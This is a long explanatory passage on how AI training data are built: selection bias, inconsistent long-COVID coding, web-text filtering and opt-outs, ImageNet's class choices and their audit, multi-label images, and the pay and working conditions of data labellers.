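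Balachandar and colleagues built that national figure into their model. They also assumed that certain features affect who gets tested only through the risk of cancer, just as one might assume that a patient's height doesn't itself lead doctors to order a mammogram. On simulated data, where the right answers were known, each assumption generally made the estimates more accurate. On the real data, the model's risk scores predicted diagnoses, and using the national figure made its conclusions more plausible. But the figure fixes only the overall rate, so the model's estimate of which untested women had cancer still depends on its assumptions.

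A more direct remedy is to make some decisions at random. A bank could approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, accept the losses, and learn whether they repay. A court can't so easily jail or release people at random. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the problem affects testing as well as training, because the test data come from the decision system that developers hope to improve.

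### One code, several meanings

A dataset with an entry in every row can also mix different things under one name. American hospitals received a diagnosis code for long COVID, U09.9, in October 2021. *Coding long COVID* notes that this was nearly two years after patients began describing the condition, so the lack of a code in earlier records is not evidence that a patient was healthy.

*Characterization of Post–COVID-19 Definitions and Clinical Coding Practices* (Maripuri, Dey and colleagues, 2024) examined how three health systems used the code. Clinical reviewers read the notes of 900 patients and looked for at least two new symptoms that had lasted 60 days or more, including at least one from a list of 11 common symptoms. This was the study's working version of the World Health Organization's definition.

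| Health system | Patients with the code who met the definition | Patients meeting the definition who had the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.8% | 15% |
| 2 | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 23.2% | 19.1% |

At system 2, the code marked a small group of patients, most of whom met the definition. At the other two systems, it caught a larger share of the cases, but it also marked many patients who did not meet the definition. From these percentages, we can estimate that there are about 12,700 real cases for every 1,000 coded patients at system 2 and about 1,200 at system 3. Both figures are rough because reviewers read only 200 to 500 charts at each system. Part of the mismatch also comes from the choice of definition, since more coded patients met the looser definitions. At the only system with two reviewers, the two agreed on 80 per cent of the few charts they both read.

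If developers pool these records, their model may learn how each hospital assigns codes as well as who is ill. Each added hospital would bring its own coding habits. *Insights from an N3C RECOVER EHR-based cohort study characterizing SARS-CoV-2 reinfections* kept only hospital sites that had used the long-COVID codes at least 250 times. This rule removes sites that rarely used the codes, but the remaining sites may still have used them inaccurately, and the rule also drops every patient at the excluded sites.

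A better check is to review a random sample of charts at each institution, as Maripuri and colleagues did, and to record the source of each label in a column. Another is to compare the labels with symptoms that patients report themselves, as Castro, Gainer and colleagues (2026) do in *Characterization and validation of EHR computable phenotypes for Long COVID*. These checks can correct a hospital's total, but they don't identify the wrong labels in unreviewed charts.

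### How web pages become training text

The text that trains a chatbot comes from a much larger convenience sample. Developers differ in the details and the order, but most filter the web in roughly these steps:

1. A crawler follows links from page to page and saves copies. It is less likely to find sites that few others link to, and it cannot see conversations that people never put online.
2. A program extracts the text and estimates its language. Pages that fall below a set probability of being in the desired language drop out.
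3. Blocklists remove pages from listed sites, or pages that contain listed words.
4. A quality classifier, a small model trained on examples of good and ordinary text, scores the remaining pages. Developers keep those above a threshold.
5. Deduplication removes repeats. For near-copies, a program compares short runs of words and discards pages that share most of them.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined what such filters had removed from C4, a collection of English pages that Google researchers made from a 2019 crawl. C4's blocklist deleted any page containing one of about 400 mostly sexual or obscene words. It removed about 30 million of 395 million pages, which held about a fifth of the text. In a sample of 100,000 deleted pages, only 31 per cent fell into groups that were mainly sexual, while other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or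 politics. The blocklist also removed 42 per cent of the pages that a dialect classifier judged to be in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6 per cent of those in White-aligned English. The classifier is imperfect, but the difference is too large to dismiss for that reason.

The quality classifier for OpenAI's GPT-3 was trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had recommended. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt it and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas. Its scores did not correlate with the factual reliability of news outlets or with the literary prizes that books had won. The classifier had learned to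 recognise text that resembled its training examples, and developers would be wrong to treat that resemblance as quality in general.

By the mid-2020s many developers had replaced such examples with written criteria. For FineWeb-Edu, a public collection that Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues released in 2024, a large language model scored nearly half a million pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. A smaller classifier, trained on those scores, then rated the rest, and the filtering kept about 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. An outsider can read the criterion and object to it, which is harder when pages are chosen for resembling Wikipedia. The same group's FineWeb2 (2025) covers more than a thousand languages, with filters adjusted for each, because a rule about word length or punctuation that suits English can work badly in another language. For its Olmo 3 models, also from 2025, the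 research institute Ai2 sorted web pages by topic and quality, dropped the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the best ones.

Audits of newer filters have found similar problems. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran ten filters on the websites of people who described themselves on an "about" page. Some quality classifiers in effect selected by topic, and some language detectors missed English written in certain parts of the world. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) also found that quality filters change the mix of topics without anyone choosing the new mix. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and tested filters meant to remove harmful text. The filters removed it, but also left groups that face discrimination even more under-represented.

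There are still good reasons to filter the crawl. Raw web text is full of menus, spam and copies, and its contents already depend on who publishes and who links. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4. Models trained without the duplicates reproduced memorised text about a tenth as often. Filtering for educational value raised a test model's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, from 33 to 37 per cent, and its score on the science questions of ARC from 46 to 57 per cent. Those are real gains, although tests made of exam questions favour pages that read like textbooks.

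Safety is another reason to filter. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text about dangerous biology before training. The resulting models knew less about the subject and were hard to teach it afterwards, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that filtering out rude or hateful text makes a model less likely to produce such text but also worse at recognising it.

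Developers can partly correct a filter's imbalance by lowering its threshold for some sources or repeating pages from them, as long as they still have the pages. Neither method can add material that people never wrote publicly, and repeating pages in a neglected dialect gives that dialect more influence without adding new speakers, subjects or opinions.

### Websites that opt out

Website owners can also restrict what developers collect. A file called robots.txt tells crawlers which pages they may visit, though crawlers can ignore it. For *Consent in Crisis* (2024), the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who audit training data, checked about 14,000 web domains. Between 2023 and 2024, restrictions in these files came to cover at least 5 per cent of the text in C4, and at least 28 per cent of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. The share was higher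 for those sources because major publishers had opted out much more often than small sites. Including restrictions in sites' terms of service raises the share of C4 covered to about 45 per cent.

Later figures for news sites show the same unevenness. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that the share of reputable news sites blocking at least one AI crawler rose from 23 per cent in September 2023 to nearly 60 per cent in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share was 9 per cent. A developer who respects these requests therefore loses reliable news faster than unreliable news. In Meng's terms, ρ is no longer close to zero, and crawling more of the open sites does not return it there.

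How much a model loses when sites opt out depends on whether the same facts appear elsewhere. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with and without those sites. On general knowledge there was almost no difference, since other sites repeat most common facts. In specialised fields such as biomedicine, leaving out the major publishers lowered the scores. Developers can fill that gap by paying for licences, if the publishers are willing to sell.

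## Dividing the world into classes

Before anyone can label the items, someone has to decide which labels exist. This list of classes limits what a model can output, and collecting more examples doesn't change the list. A forum filter with two classes can't mark a post as borderline, and a dataset of faces with two genders has no correct label for a person who is neither.

### What a cut-off throws away

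Suppose the forum's moderators score posts for severity from 0 to 10 and then label a post hateful if it scores 5 or more. Posts that score 4.9 and 5.1 get opposite labels despite being almost equally severe, while posts that score 5.1 and 9.8 get the same label. Because the training algorithm uses the labels and not the scores, it pushes the model to separate the first pair but not the second.

Scores also vary from one reading to the next. If their standard deviation is 0.5, a post that averages 4.9 will be labelled hateful 42 per cent of the time, and one that averages 5.1 will be labelled hateful 58 per cent of the time. Two readers of the second post will disagree about its label nearly half the time, while a post that averages 9.8 will almost never change class. More posts would help a model locate the cut-off, but they would not restore the difference between a 7 and a 9.8. The moderators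 can keep that difference by storing the scores and applying the cut-off only when the filter has to act.

Classes with no scale behind them have the same weakness. Anyone can merge two classes later, but splitting one requires going back to the items. The mushroom dataset, for example, counts species of unknown edibility as poisonous. If it had put them in a third class, a cook could still have treated them as poisonous, and a biologist studying toxins could have left them out. As Högberg and colleagues point out, nobody knows how many papers would have reached different conclusions with all three classes.

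Merging classes also raises a model's score, as on the Martian terrain, where accuracy was 74 per cent with 14 types and 92 per cent with 5. Random guessing improves too, from about 7 per cent with 14 equally common types to 20 per cent with 5. If the first model got 260 of 1,000 pixels wrong, and 180 of those errors confused two types that were later merged, converting its answers to the five broader classes would raise its accuracy to 92 per cent without any retraining. Only a score above that would show that the shorter list had made the terrain easier to learn.

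### How ImageNet got its classes

ImageNet, which first appeared in 2009, holds about 14 million pictures in 21,841 classes. Researchers competed every year to classify pictures from 1,000 of those classes, and a neural network's victory in 2012 helped start the present era of AI. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), several of whom had built ImageNet, describe how it came about.

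The makers took their classes from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms such as "car" and "auto" into one concept and arranges the concepts in a tree, with chairs under seats and seats under furniture. For each noun, a program sent queries to several search engines, which matched words in captions and tags because they could not analyse the pictures. Only about a tenth of the results showed the right thing, so the makers hired more than 50,000 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to check 160 million candidate pictures. A worker saw one concept, such as "Burmese cat", with its definition and a set of pictures, and clicked on every picture that contained it. A picture entered the collection if enough workers agreed.

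This procedure was practical because no worker could keep 21,841 classes in mind, but it let workers only confirm or reject a word that WordNet and a search engine had already supplied. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found a school bus labelled "passenger car" and a feather boa labelled "quill". Either label can seem plausible to someone who hasn't seen the alternative. People also tend to say yes when asked whether something is in a picture, so Yang and colleagues suspect that workers accepted some pictures on weak evidence.

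The procedure produced worse results with words for people. A search for an insult returns photographs that somebody has captioned with it, and the workers then judge from appearance whether the word fits the people in them. In *Excavating AI* (September 2019), the media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen found a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser", a young woman on a beach towel labelled "kleptomaniac", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane labelled "snob". There were separate classes for assistant and associate professors, although the two ranks don't look different. Crawford and Paglen also trained a program, ImageNet Roulette, on only the classes of people and put it online, where it labelled any photograph a visitor uploaded. The Art Newspaper (2019) printed a complaint from a user whom the program labelled only by race, whichever picture they tried.

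### The makers' audit

In 2009 ImageNet's makers removed every class whose WordNet definition labelled it offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur, but some offensive classes had no such label. Yang and colleagues later reviewed the classes of people again in two steps.

| Stage | Classes of people left | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Without "unsafe" classes | 1,239 | 577,244 |
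| Without classes that are hard to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

Twelve graduate students from four countries judged which classes were unsafe. They marked a class if it was offensive in itself or might offend if misapplied, and they were told to mark any class they were unsure about. The 1,593 unsafe classes therefore include "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" as well as slurs.

Next, online workers rated how easily each remaining word brings an image to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy), and Yang and colleagues recommended keeping the classes that averaged at least 4. "Cashier" met the cutoff with 4.20, while "bookworm" (3.77) and "hobbyist" (1.20) fell short. Each average comes from about nine ratings. If single ratings typically differ from the average by a point, an average of nine typically shifts by about a third of a point by chance, so another nine workers could easily have put "cashier"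 below 4 or "bookworm" above it.

The ratings are also a proxy for how easily a class can be recognised in a picture. Yang and colleagues instead measured how easily people could imagine each class, because psychologists already had a tested way to do that. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0, perhaps because many raters have one, but nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. "Cotter", an old word for a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70 and "peasant" 3.36, probably because fewer raters knew the word "cotter". Yang and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

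High accuracy doesn't show that a class makes sense either. Yang and colleagues trained a model on 143 of the classes that had passed the first step. It recognised "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, with 89 per cent accuracy, because many of the pictures showed old artefacts instead of people. In a research post, Yang and colleagues report that pictures of Bahamians mostly show traditional costumes that Bahamians wear only on special occasions. A model can score well on such classes by recognising the artefacts or costumes, without being able to recognise the people who belong to them.

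ImageNet's makers announced on its website in 2021 that they had removed 2,702 classes of people, which leaves 130, not 158. They did not change the 1,000 contest classes, only three of which describe people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). Most research used the contest classes, so most models trained on ImageNet never learned the insulting labels.

Yang and colleagues began their audit in September 2018, blocked downloads of the full collection in January 2019 and submitted their paper that August, so the essay did not prompt the audit. They announced their findings five days after Crawford and Paglen's exhibition opened in Milan, so the publicity may have affected the timing. The publicity also led people to scrutinise other collections. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna, 2021) recounts that Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found slurs among the labels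 of 80 Million Tiny Images, which also took its classes from WordNet. Its makers withdrew the whole collection.

Crawford and Paglen argue that after such a withdrawal, people who have already downloaded the dataset can go on using it, while researchers tracing a fault in a finished system can no longer examine the pictures and labels behind it. ImageNet's makers removed the images but published the list of deleted classes, which at least leaves a record of what was wrong.

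### The case against Crawford and Paglen

Michael Lyons, who co-created JAFFE, one of the face collections in the exhibition, published two detailed rebuttals. JAFFE contains 213 photographs of ten Japanese women posing six expressions and a neutral face. Crawford and Paglen described it as a dataset for teaching machines to recognise emotions, and interpreted it as assuming that a face reveals a person's true emotional state. In *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, Lyons (2020) replied that his team had photographed the women to compare a mathematical model of face perception with the judgments of human viewers. JAFFE's documentation describes the expressions as posed and cautions that they are always mixtures of emotions. Lyons also objected that the exhibition displayed the women's faces without their consent, although the essay criticised others for using people's photographs without consent.

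The record supports Lyons on both points. According to Crawford and Paglen's *Correction to: Excavating AI* (2021), the editor of *AI & Society*, which had republished the essay, removed the sentence about JAFFE's purpose and a figure that raised copyright and consent concerns. But Lyons does not dispute the essay's account of the ImageNet labels, which an audit by ImageNet's own makers supports. Lyons also says that JAFFE later became a common test for expression-recognition software, and doubts that many engineers who used it had thought much about the psychology of emotion. The essay was wrong about why JAFFE was made, but its criticism applies to some later uses.

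Crawford and Paglen draw the much wider conclusion from these cases that there is no "neutral," "natural," or "apolitical" vantage point from which to build training data. Their evidence is strong for judgmental classes such as "loser", and for classes such as "debtor", which nobody can see in a face. It is weaker for "apple", which they concede might seem reasonably uncontroversial. Somebody chose to have a class of apples, but a label on a picture of an apple can still be correct by a stated definition. They also reject any easy technical fix, including deleting offensive terms. Brown (2025), in *Ethics and AI Classification*, finds Crawford's later book *Atlas of AI* ambiguous about whether such problems can be solved. ImageNet's history suggests that some can. Deleting a slur solves the problem of that slur, but whether "bookworm" belongs in a collection of pictures is a judgment that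 a different team could make differently.

### Photographs with several right answers

Labelling objects raises fewer moral questions, but a single label often fails to describe everything in a picture. *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021) gives the example of a photograph labelled "ox" that also shows a barn and a fence, both of which are ImageNet classes. During training, programs usually cut random pieces out of each picture so that the model learns to recognise things at different positions and sizes. *Re-labeling ImageNet* points out that one piece may contain only the barn. That piece still has the label "ox", so the model is penalised for correctly answering "barn".

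To find out how common this is, Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for the 50,000 pictures that researchers use to test models. They kept the old label where six models all agreed with it, and sent the other 24,889 pictures to paid raters. Five raters saw each picture with up to eight candidate labels, and answered yes or no to each label if they were 95 per cent sure, and maybe otherwise. About 29 per cent of the relabelled pictures showed several objects, or one object with two names on the list. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook".

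When a picture had several correct labels, models learned to guess which one ImageNet had recorded. Most pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that chose at random among the correct labels would match ImageNet's label for this class about 30 per cent of the time, yet two leading models reached 71 per cent. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the pictures, for instance if the computer takes up more space in those labelled as computers. But there is no such difference between "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Beyer and colleagues conclude that a significant fraction of the progress on ImageNet came from learning the quirks of its labelling procedure.

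Estimates of how many pictures need more than one label depend on how they are counted. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) puts the share at about 16 per cent. It uses the labels from Beyer and colleagues but counts over the whole test set, half of which raters never reviewed. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues examined the whole set afresh and found that 33.3 per cent of pictures needed more than one label, while another 3.8 per cent showed nothing on the list. Actions overlap even more than objects. For *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025), eight people relabelled 25,200 photographs that had each carried a single verb and found that an average of 4.7 verbs applied.

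Volkov and colleagues expected that studying ImageNet's known faults would let them write reliable guidelines in advance, but their seven trained labellers kept finding cases that the definitions did not cover, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. The team first asked for every visible object. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how closely each person looked, and the team switched to objects that stand out at first sight. It also added marks for toys and drawings, for reflections, and for objects that people can identify only by reading text in the picture. Users can now choose whether to keep toy guns or filter them out.

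### Classes for gender and emotion

UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 faces, labels every person as male (0) or female (1) and as one of five races: White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others". Scheuerman and colleagues cite an earlier study, co-written by Scheuerman, which found that the makers of face datasets tend to present such classes as natural or unchangeable. Yang and colleagues were more cautious when they checked who appears in ImageNet. They asked workers to record each person's apparent gender, not their gender identity, as male, female or unsure.

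Two workers were enough to reach agreement on 71 per cent of the 13,900 pictures, and workers seldom chose "unsure" except for newborn babies and for scuba divers in masks and suits. In social science terms, the labels are fairly reliable as a record of appearance, but nobody has tested their validity as a record of identity, which would mean checking whether they match how the people in the photographs describe themselves. This is difficult with pictures from the web because there is usually nobody to ask.

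JAFFE allows a better test for emotions because its makers knew which expression each woman meant to pose. Sixty Japanese women rated every picture from 1 to 5 on each of six words, such as "anger" and "fear". *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (Lyons, 2021) reports that the highest-rated word matched the intended expression for every happy pose and 97 per cent of the sad ones, but for only 25 per cent of the fearful ones, which viewers more often rated highest for surprise or disgust. Viewers also saw expressions in the poses meant to be neutral.

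Viewers from different countries also disagreed. In a later study that Lyons worked on, 82 per cent of Japanese participants but 34 per cent of Americans classified one pose as anger. For one pose of disgust, the figures were 66 and 18 per cent. Lyons gives these two pictures as examples, so the typical gap may be smaller. Still, whether "anger" is the right label for the first picture depends on which country's viewers are asked, and thousands of extra labels from either country would only make that country's answer more certain. The women were posing, so none of these figures shows what they felt.

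### Whom a list of classes serves

Geoffrey Bowker, who called raw data an oxymoron, and the sociologist Susan Leigh Star argued in their 1999 book *Sorting Things Out* that every classification favours some points of view and neglects others, making some people's work easier and leaving others to cope with categories that fit poorly. They regarded this as unavoidable and not bad in itself, but they wanted those who classify to treat their decisions as ethical choices. One of their main cases was the International Classification of Diseases, a list of codes that hospitals and statisticians use around the world. It lets countries compare their causes of death, but patients whose illness has no code are much harder to find in the records, as with long COVID in the American version until October 2021.

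The burden can also come from a class's place in the hierarchy. Crawford and Paglen recall that the Library of Congress once filed books on gay and lesbian themes under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes". The scheme worked for librarians, since readers could find the books, but it insulted the people the books were about. The library changed the heading in 1972 after a campaign by a group within the American Library Association.

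People need categories to act. A filter must delete a post or leave it up, a cook must eat a mushroom or throw it away, and a space agency must choose a landing site. Even people who want to expose unfair treatment need classes. Workers had to sort skin into light, medium and dark before Yang and colleagues could report that the average share of pictures showing dark-skinned people was only 6.2 per cent.

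Bowker and Star can accept all of this, since they don't propose to abolish categories. The reply also proves less than it may seem to, because a dataset can store more than the decision someone has to make when they act. The cook could have chosen just as easily if the mushroom dataset had kept its third class.

A system with better classes may still be one that nobody should build. Lyons argues that even if engineers and scholars corrected every label in the face datasets, surveillance would still give the people who watch power over the people they watch.

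### Ways to lose less

Dataset makers have several alternatives to forcing each item into exactly one class.

| Remedy | When it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Several labels per item | More than one class applies | More work, and scores that are not comparable with old ones |
| A graded scale | Cases differ in degree | More ratings, and a cut-off is still needed before acting |
| "Cannot tell" | The item lacks the evidence | Gaps in the data, often for unknown reasons |
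| Self-description | Only the person knows the answer | Contact with every person, and their consent |
| Dropping the class | The class insults people, or nobody can see it | No way to study the people it covered |

Giving each ImageNet photograph several labels suits the pictures but makes the test easier, because a model scores a point for naming any one of the objects. Volkov and colleagues therefore also test models on pieces cut out of the photographs, each with a single labelled object. Labelling every object by hand is too expensive for the 1.28 million training pictures, so *Re-labeling ImageNet* uses scores that a program computes for each region of a picture.

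A graded scale suits JAFFE, where a face can get 4 for surprise and 3 for fear, and a researcher can see that the two are close. It wouldn't help with "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which don't differ in degree. An average also doesn't show whether all the viewers saw a little anger or half of them saw a lot, so the makers should keep the individual ratings as well.

A "cannot tell" option is easy to add, and it stops labellers from guessing. But Yang and colleagues used "unsure" both for pictures with unclear cues and for people whose gender expression fits neither of the other answers. Someone who later uses the data can't tell whether "unsure" refers to a diver in a mask or a non-binary person. Separate answers for the two cases would have avoided this.

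The list also needs a class for items that fit none of the others. Crawford and Paglen describe a dataset for training drones to spot violence, in which volunteers acted out punching, stabbing, shooting, kicking and strangling. The dataset had no class for harmless actions that look violent. A model trained on such data has no examples from which to learn to tell a punch from a friendly slap on the back.

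Self-descriptions and viewers' ratings measure different things, so the right label depends on its use. A model meant to predict how strangers will read a face should be trained on viewers' ratings rather than the poser's intention. A clinic that wants to address its patients correctly should ask them. Dataset makers who recruit their own volunteers, as JAFFE's did, can ask them for self-descriptions, but those who collect photographs from the web mostly can't.

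Slurs should be dropped as classes, but dropping gender or skin colour also removes the means of checking for unequal treatment. As a compromise, Yang and colleagues decided not to publish their labels for individual pictures, because a wrong label could distress the person shown, and planned a tool that would let users request a more balanced set of pictures for a class such as "programmer". The tool would let users even out the numbers of men and women in their training data, but they could not use the labels to measure whether a model makes more mistakes with one group than with the other.

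## Hiring, paying and managing the people who label

Once the classes exist, somebody has to look at each item and choose its class. The company that needs the labels usually buys this work through one or more other companies rather than employing labellers itself. Each of these intermediaries makes decisions that affect the labellers, the labels or both.

### From the AI company to the labeller

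Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together buy data work from at least 30 intermediaries, according to SOMO's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026). SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that investigates multinational corporations, counted 18 suppliers for Amazon and 15 each for Google and Microsoft. It relied on public information, and AI companies seldom name their suppliers, so the true numbers may be higher.

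A typical chain has three or four links:

1. The AI company sets the purpose, the classes, the budget and the deadline. It often supplies the software on which the labellers work.
2. A contractor turns the client's wishes into instructions, agrees a price and a quality standard, and checks the results.
3. Sometimes a staffing firm hires the labellers for the contractor, and decides whether they count as employees and whether they get sick pay.
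4. The labeller decides about one item at a time.

When labelling is outsourced, the company that controls the work may owe the workers nothing. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes how Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco, employed people in Nairobi to label data for Meta's camera glasses. Sama tracked their attendance, while Meta supplied the software and recorded their output and bathroom breaks. In February 2026, a Swedish newspaper reported that the glasses were capturing intimate scenes. One labeller told Arends that Meta emptied the work queues around midnight that day. In April, after Meta ended the contract, Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies. Meta says Sama was the employer, and Sama says it followed Kenyan law.

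Contractors often depend on a single client. Dias (2026) reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that SOMO found one that earned 48 per cent of its profits from one technology company. Google's parent company supplied about a third of the revenue of Appen, a large labelling platform, until Google ended the contract in 2024. Dias notes that Google did so after American labellers had demanded a rise from $10 to $14 an hour. A Google spokesperson quoted in IBTimes UK's *Google Part Ways With Key Partner In Bard Development* said the company wanted its vendor operations to be as efficient as possible. The timing doesn't prove why Google ended the contract, but a contractor in Appen's position can't easily refuse a lower price or a shorter deadline.

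Labellers often don't know who the client is. Platforms give projects nicknames and make workers sign confidentiality agreements. Dias cites an investigation that found Appen's workers in Africa had unknowingly helped a secret unit of the US military.

### Crowds, offices and experts

AI companies can hire labellers in three main ways.

| | How it works | What speaks for it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
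| Open crowd platform | People sign up online, choose tasks and earn a price for each | Thousands of labellers at short notice | The client hardly knows who they are, and they can seldom ask questions |
| Managed team | A contractor's staff or regular freelancers work under supervisors | Training, and more uniform labels | Labellers may learn to follow the supervisor instead of the evidence |
| Expert market | A firm recruits doctors, lawyers or programmers | Knowledge that a general crowd lacks | High cost, and few people to compare with one another |

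ImageNet's makers used an open crowd platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk. Many clients have since moved to managed teams. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), a study of labelling offices in India, reports that clients' stated reason is better quality control. A client on a crowd platform may not know which country its labellers are in. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* reports that people buy and sell accounts on platforms such as Outlier, which belongs to the data company Scale AI, so somebody elsewhere may be using a European account.

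Experts can earn far more than other labellers. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for lawyers in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which names Mercor as one of the platforms that place professionals with AI companies. Yearly income also depends on how many hours are on offer, which the advertised rate doesn't show. Recruiters don't always use the expertise they look for. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a labeller with a doctorate said that a project had recruited biologists and then, except for one task, given them the same work as people without degrees.

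### How piecework runs

On a crowd platform, a labeller usually starts with a qualification test, often unpaid, and then waits or searches for tasks. Good tasks are taken quickly. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk from Michigan, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that workers have left their computers on overnight and started at three in the morning when well-paid work appeared.

Each task has a price and often a time limit, and a labeller who exceeds the limit may earn nothing. A former Outlier worker described tasks that gave workers two hours to provoke a chatbot into misbehaving and paid nothing if they failed.

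Platforms check the work by mixing in test items that they already have an answer to, and labellers can't tell these from the rest. The client can also reject finished work and refuse to pay. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) cites a survey in which 94 per cent of crowdworkers had at some time had work rejected or gone unpaid, and notes that some platforms let the client keep the labels anyway. The figure is a share of workers, not tasks, so it includes people to whom this happened only once.

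Labellers can lose their accounts if they miss too many test items or an automated system flags them. One Outlier worker was suspended without pay for three months and got only what looked like template replies from support. A manager then restored the account, which led the worker to suspect that no person had looked at the case before.

Without these rules, someone who clicked at random would earn more than someone who read every item. Rejecting wrong labels is a weak deterrent on its own, though. Suppose a labeller can do 40 posts an hour with 5 per cent wrong, or 30 an hour with 1 per cent wrong. If the client pays only for correct labels, the labeller is paid for 38 posts an hour when working fast and about 30 when working carefully, which is about a fifth less. The threat of suspension can make care worthwhile, but honest workers also risk suspension if the system flags them by mistake.

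### From the task price to the hourly wage

A price per task doesn't show what the labeller earns in an hour. That depends on four quantities:

hourly wage = *p* × *n* × *a* × *s*

Here *p* is the price per item, *n* is the number of items the labeller finishes in an hour of labelling, *a* is the share of those items that the client accepts, and *s* is the share of working time spent on paid tasks rather than on searching, waiting or tests.

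Dias interviewed Brazilians who checked posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen. They had to finish 40 an hour, which left 90 seconds for each, and earned $3.50 for a completed hour, or about $0.10 a post. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of workers in poorer countries, who spent 22.7 hours a week on their platforms and were paid for 14.8 of them, so *s* is about 0.65.

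| | Hourly wage |
|---|---|
| Advertised price, 40 posts an hour | $4.00 |
| Actual payment for a completed hour | $3.50 |
| After counting unpaid time | $2.28 |
| If the client also rejects one post in ten | $2.05 |
| If the labeller also takes two minutes over each post | $1.54 |

The last two rows are assumptions, and the unpaid share comes from a different group of workers. ICCR's *Exploitation of data workers* cites a lower estimate from the International Labour Organization (ILO) of 20 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, which would make the third row $2.63. Both results are above Dias's average of under $2 an hour for Brazilian data workers, but the last row shows that rejections and slower work can bring the wage below $2.

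Clients may not realise how little they are paying. The Nation points out that even well-meaning clients can underestimate how long a task takes, particularly if they have never done it themselves. They could time their own staff on a few dozen items before setting the price.

### What labellers report

The most detailed recent figures for the United States come from TechEquity, an advocacy group, and AWU-CWA, a branch of the Communications Workers of America for people who work for Google's parent company, directly or through contractors. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year.

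| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Wait at the computer for tasks at least three hours a week | 66% |
| Receive pay when there are no tasks | 30% |
| Receive no pay for qualification tests | 53% |
| Have had their account or work suspended | 31% |
| Find the standards for keeping the job completely clear | 14% |
| Rely on public assistance | 25% |

The organisers found respondents through social media and workers' own networks, after a trial with union members. People with a grievance have more reason to answer such a survey, so the percentages may be too high for American data workers as a whole. Some also rest on very few people, such as the finding that 73 per cent had at times earned less than the minimum wage, which covers only the 22 respondents who had worked out their real hourly pay. Respondents worked for 28 vendors, so the survey is better evidence that these practices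 exist at many firms than of how common each one is.

Pay is much lower elsewhere. The Sama labeller whom Arends interviewed had earned about $230 a month before tax after more than a decade with the firm. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), Michael Geoffrey Asia recalls spending eight hours a day describing every frame of pornographic videos for a labelling company, then working a second job impersonating a sex chatbot. Asia, who developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress, is now secretary general of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to strict confidentiality agreements. Equidem's *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025), based on interviews with 113 data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines, also reports trauma and drug dependency.

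Venezuela became important to the industry while its economy was collapsing. Julián Posada, a sociologist at Yale University, began studying the country's data workers in 2019, after a colleague noticed that labelling websites were getting a lot of traffic from there. The pandemic forced Posada to do the research online. The resulting book, *Platform Extractivism* (2026), which Hendrix discusses in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (2026), argues that labelling platforms profit from economic crises. On this account, a crisis leaves educated people with few other ways to earn, so low pay does not simply reflect low skill. Posada adds that doctors and lawyers are now facing similar terms.

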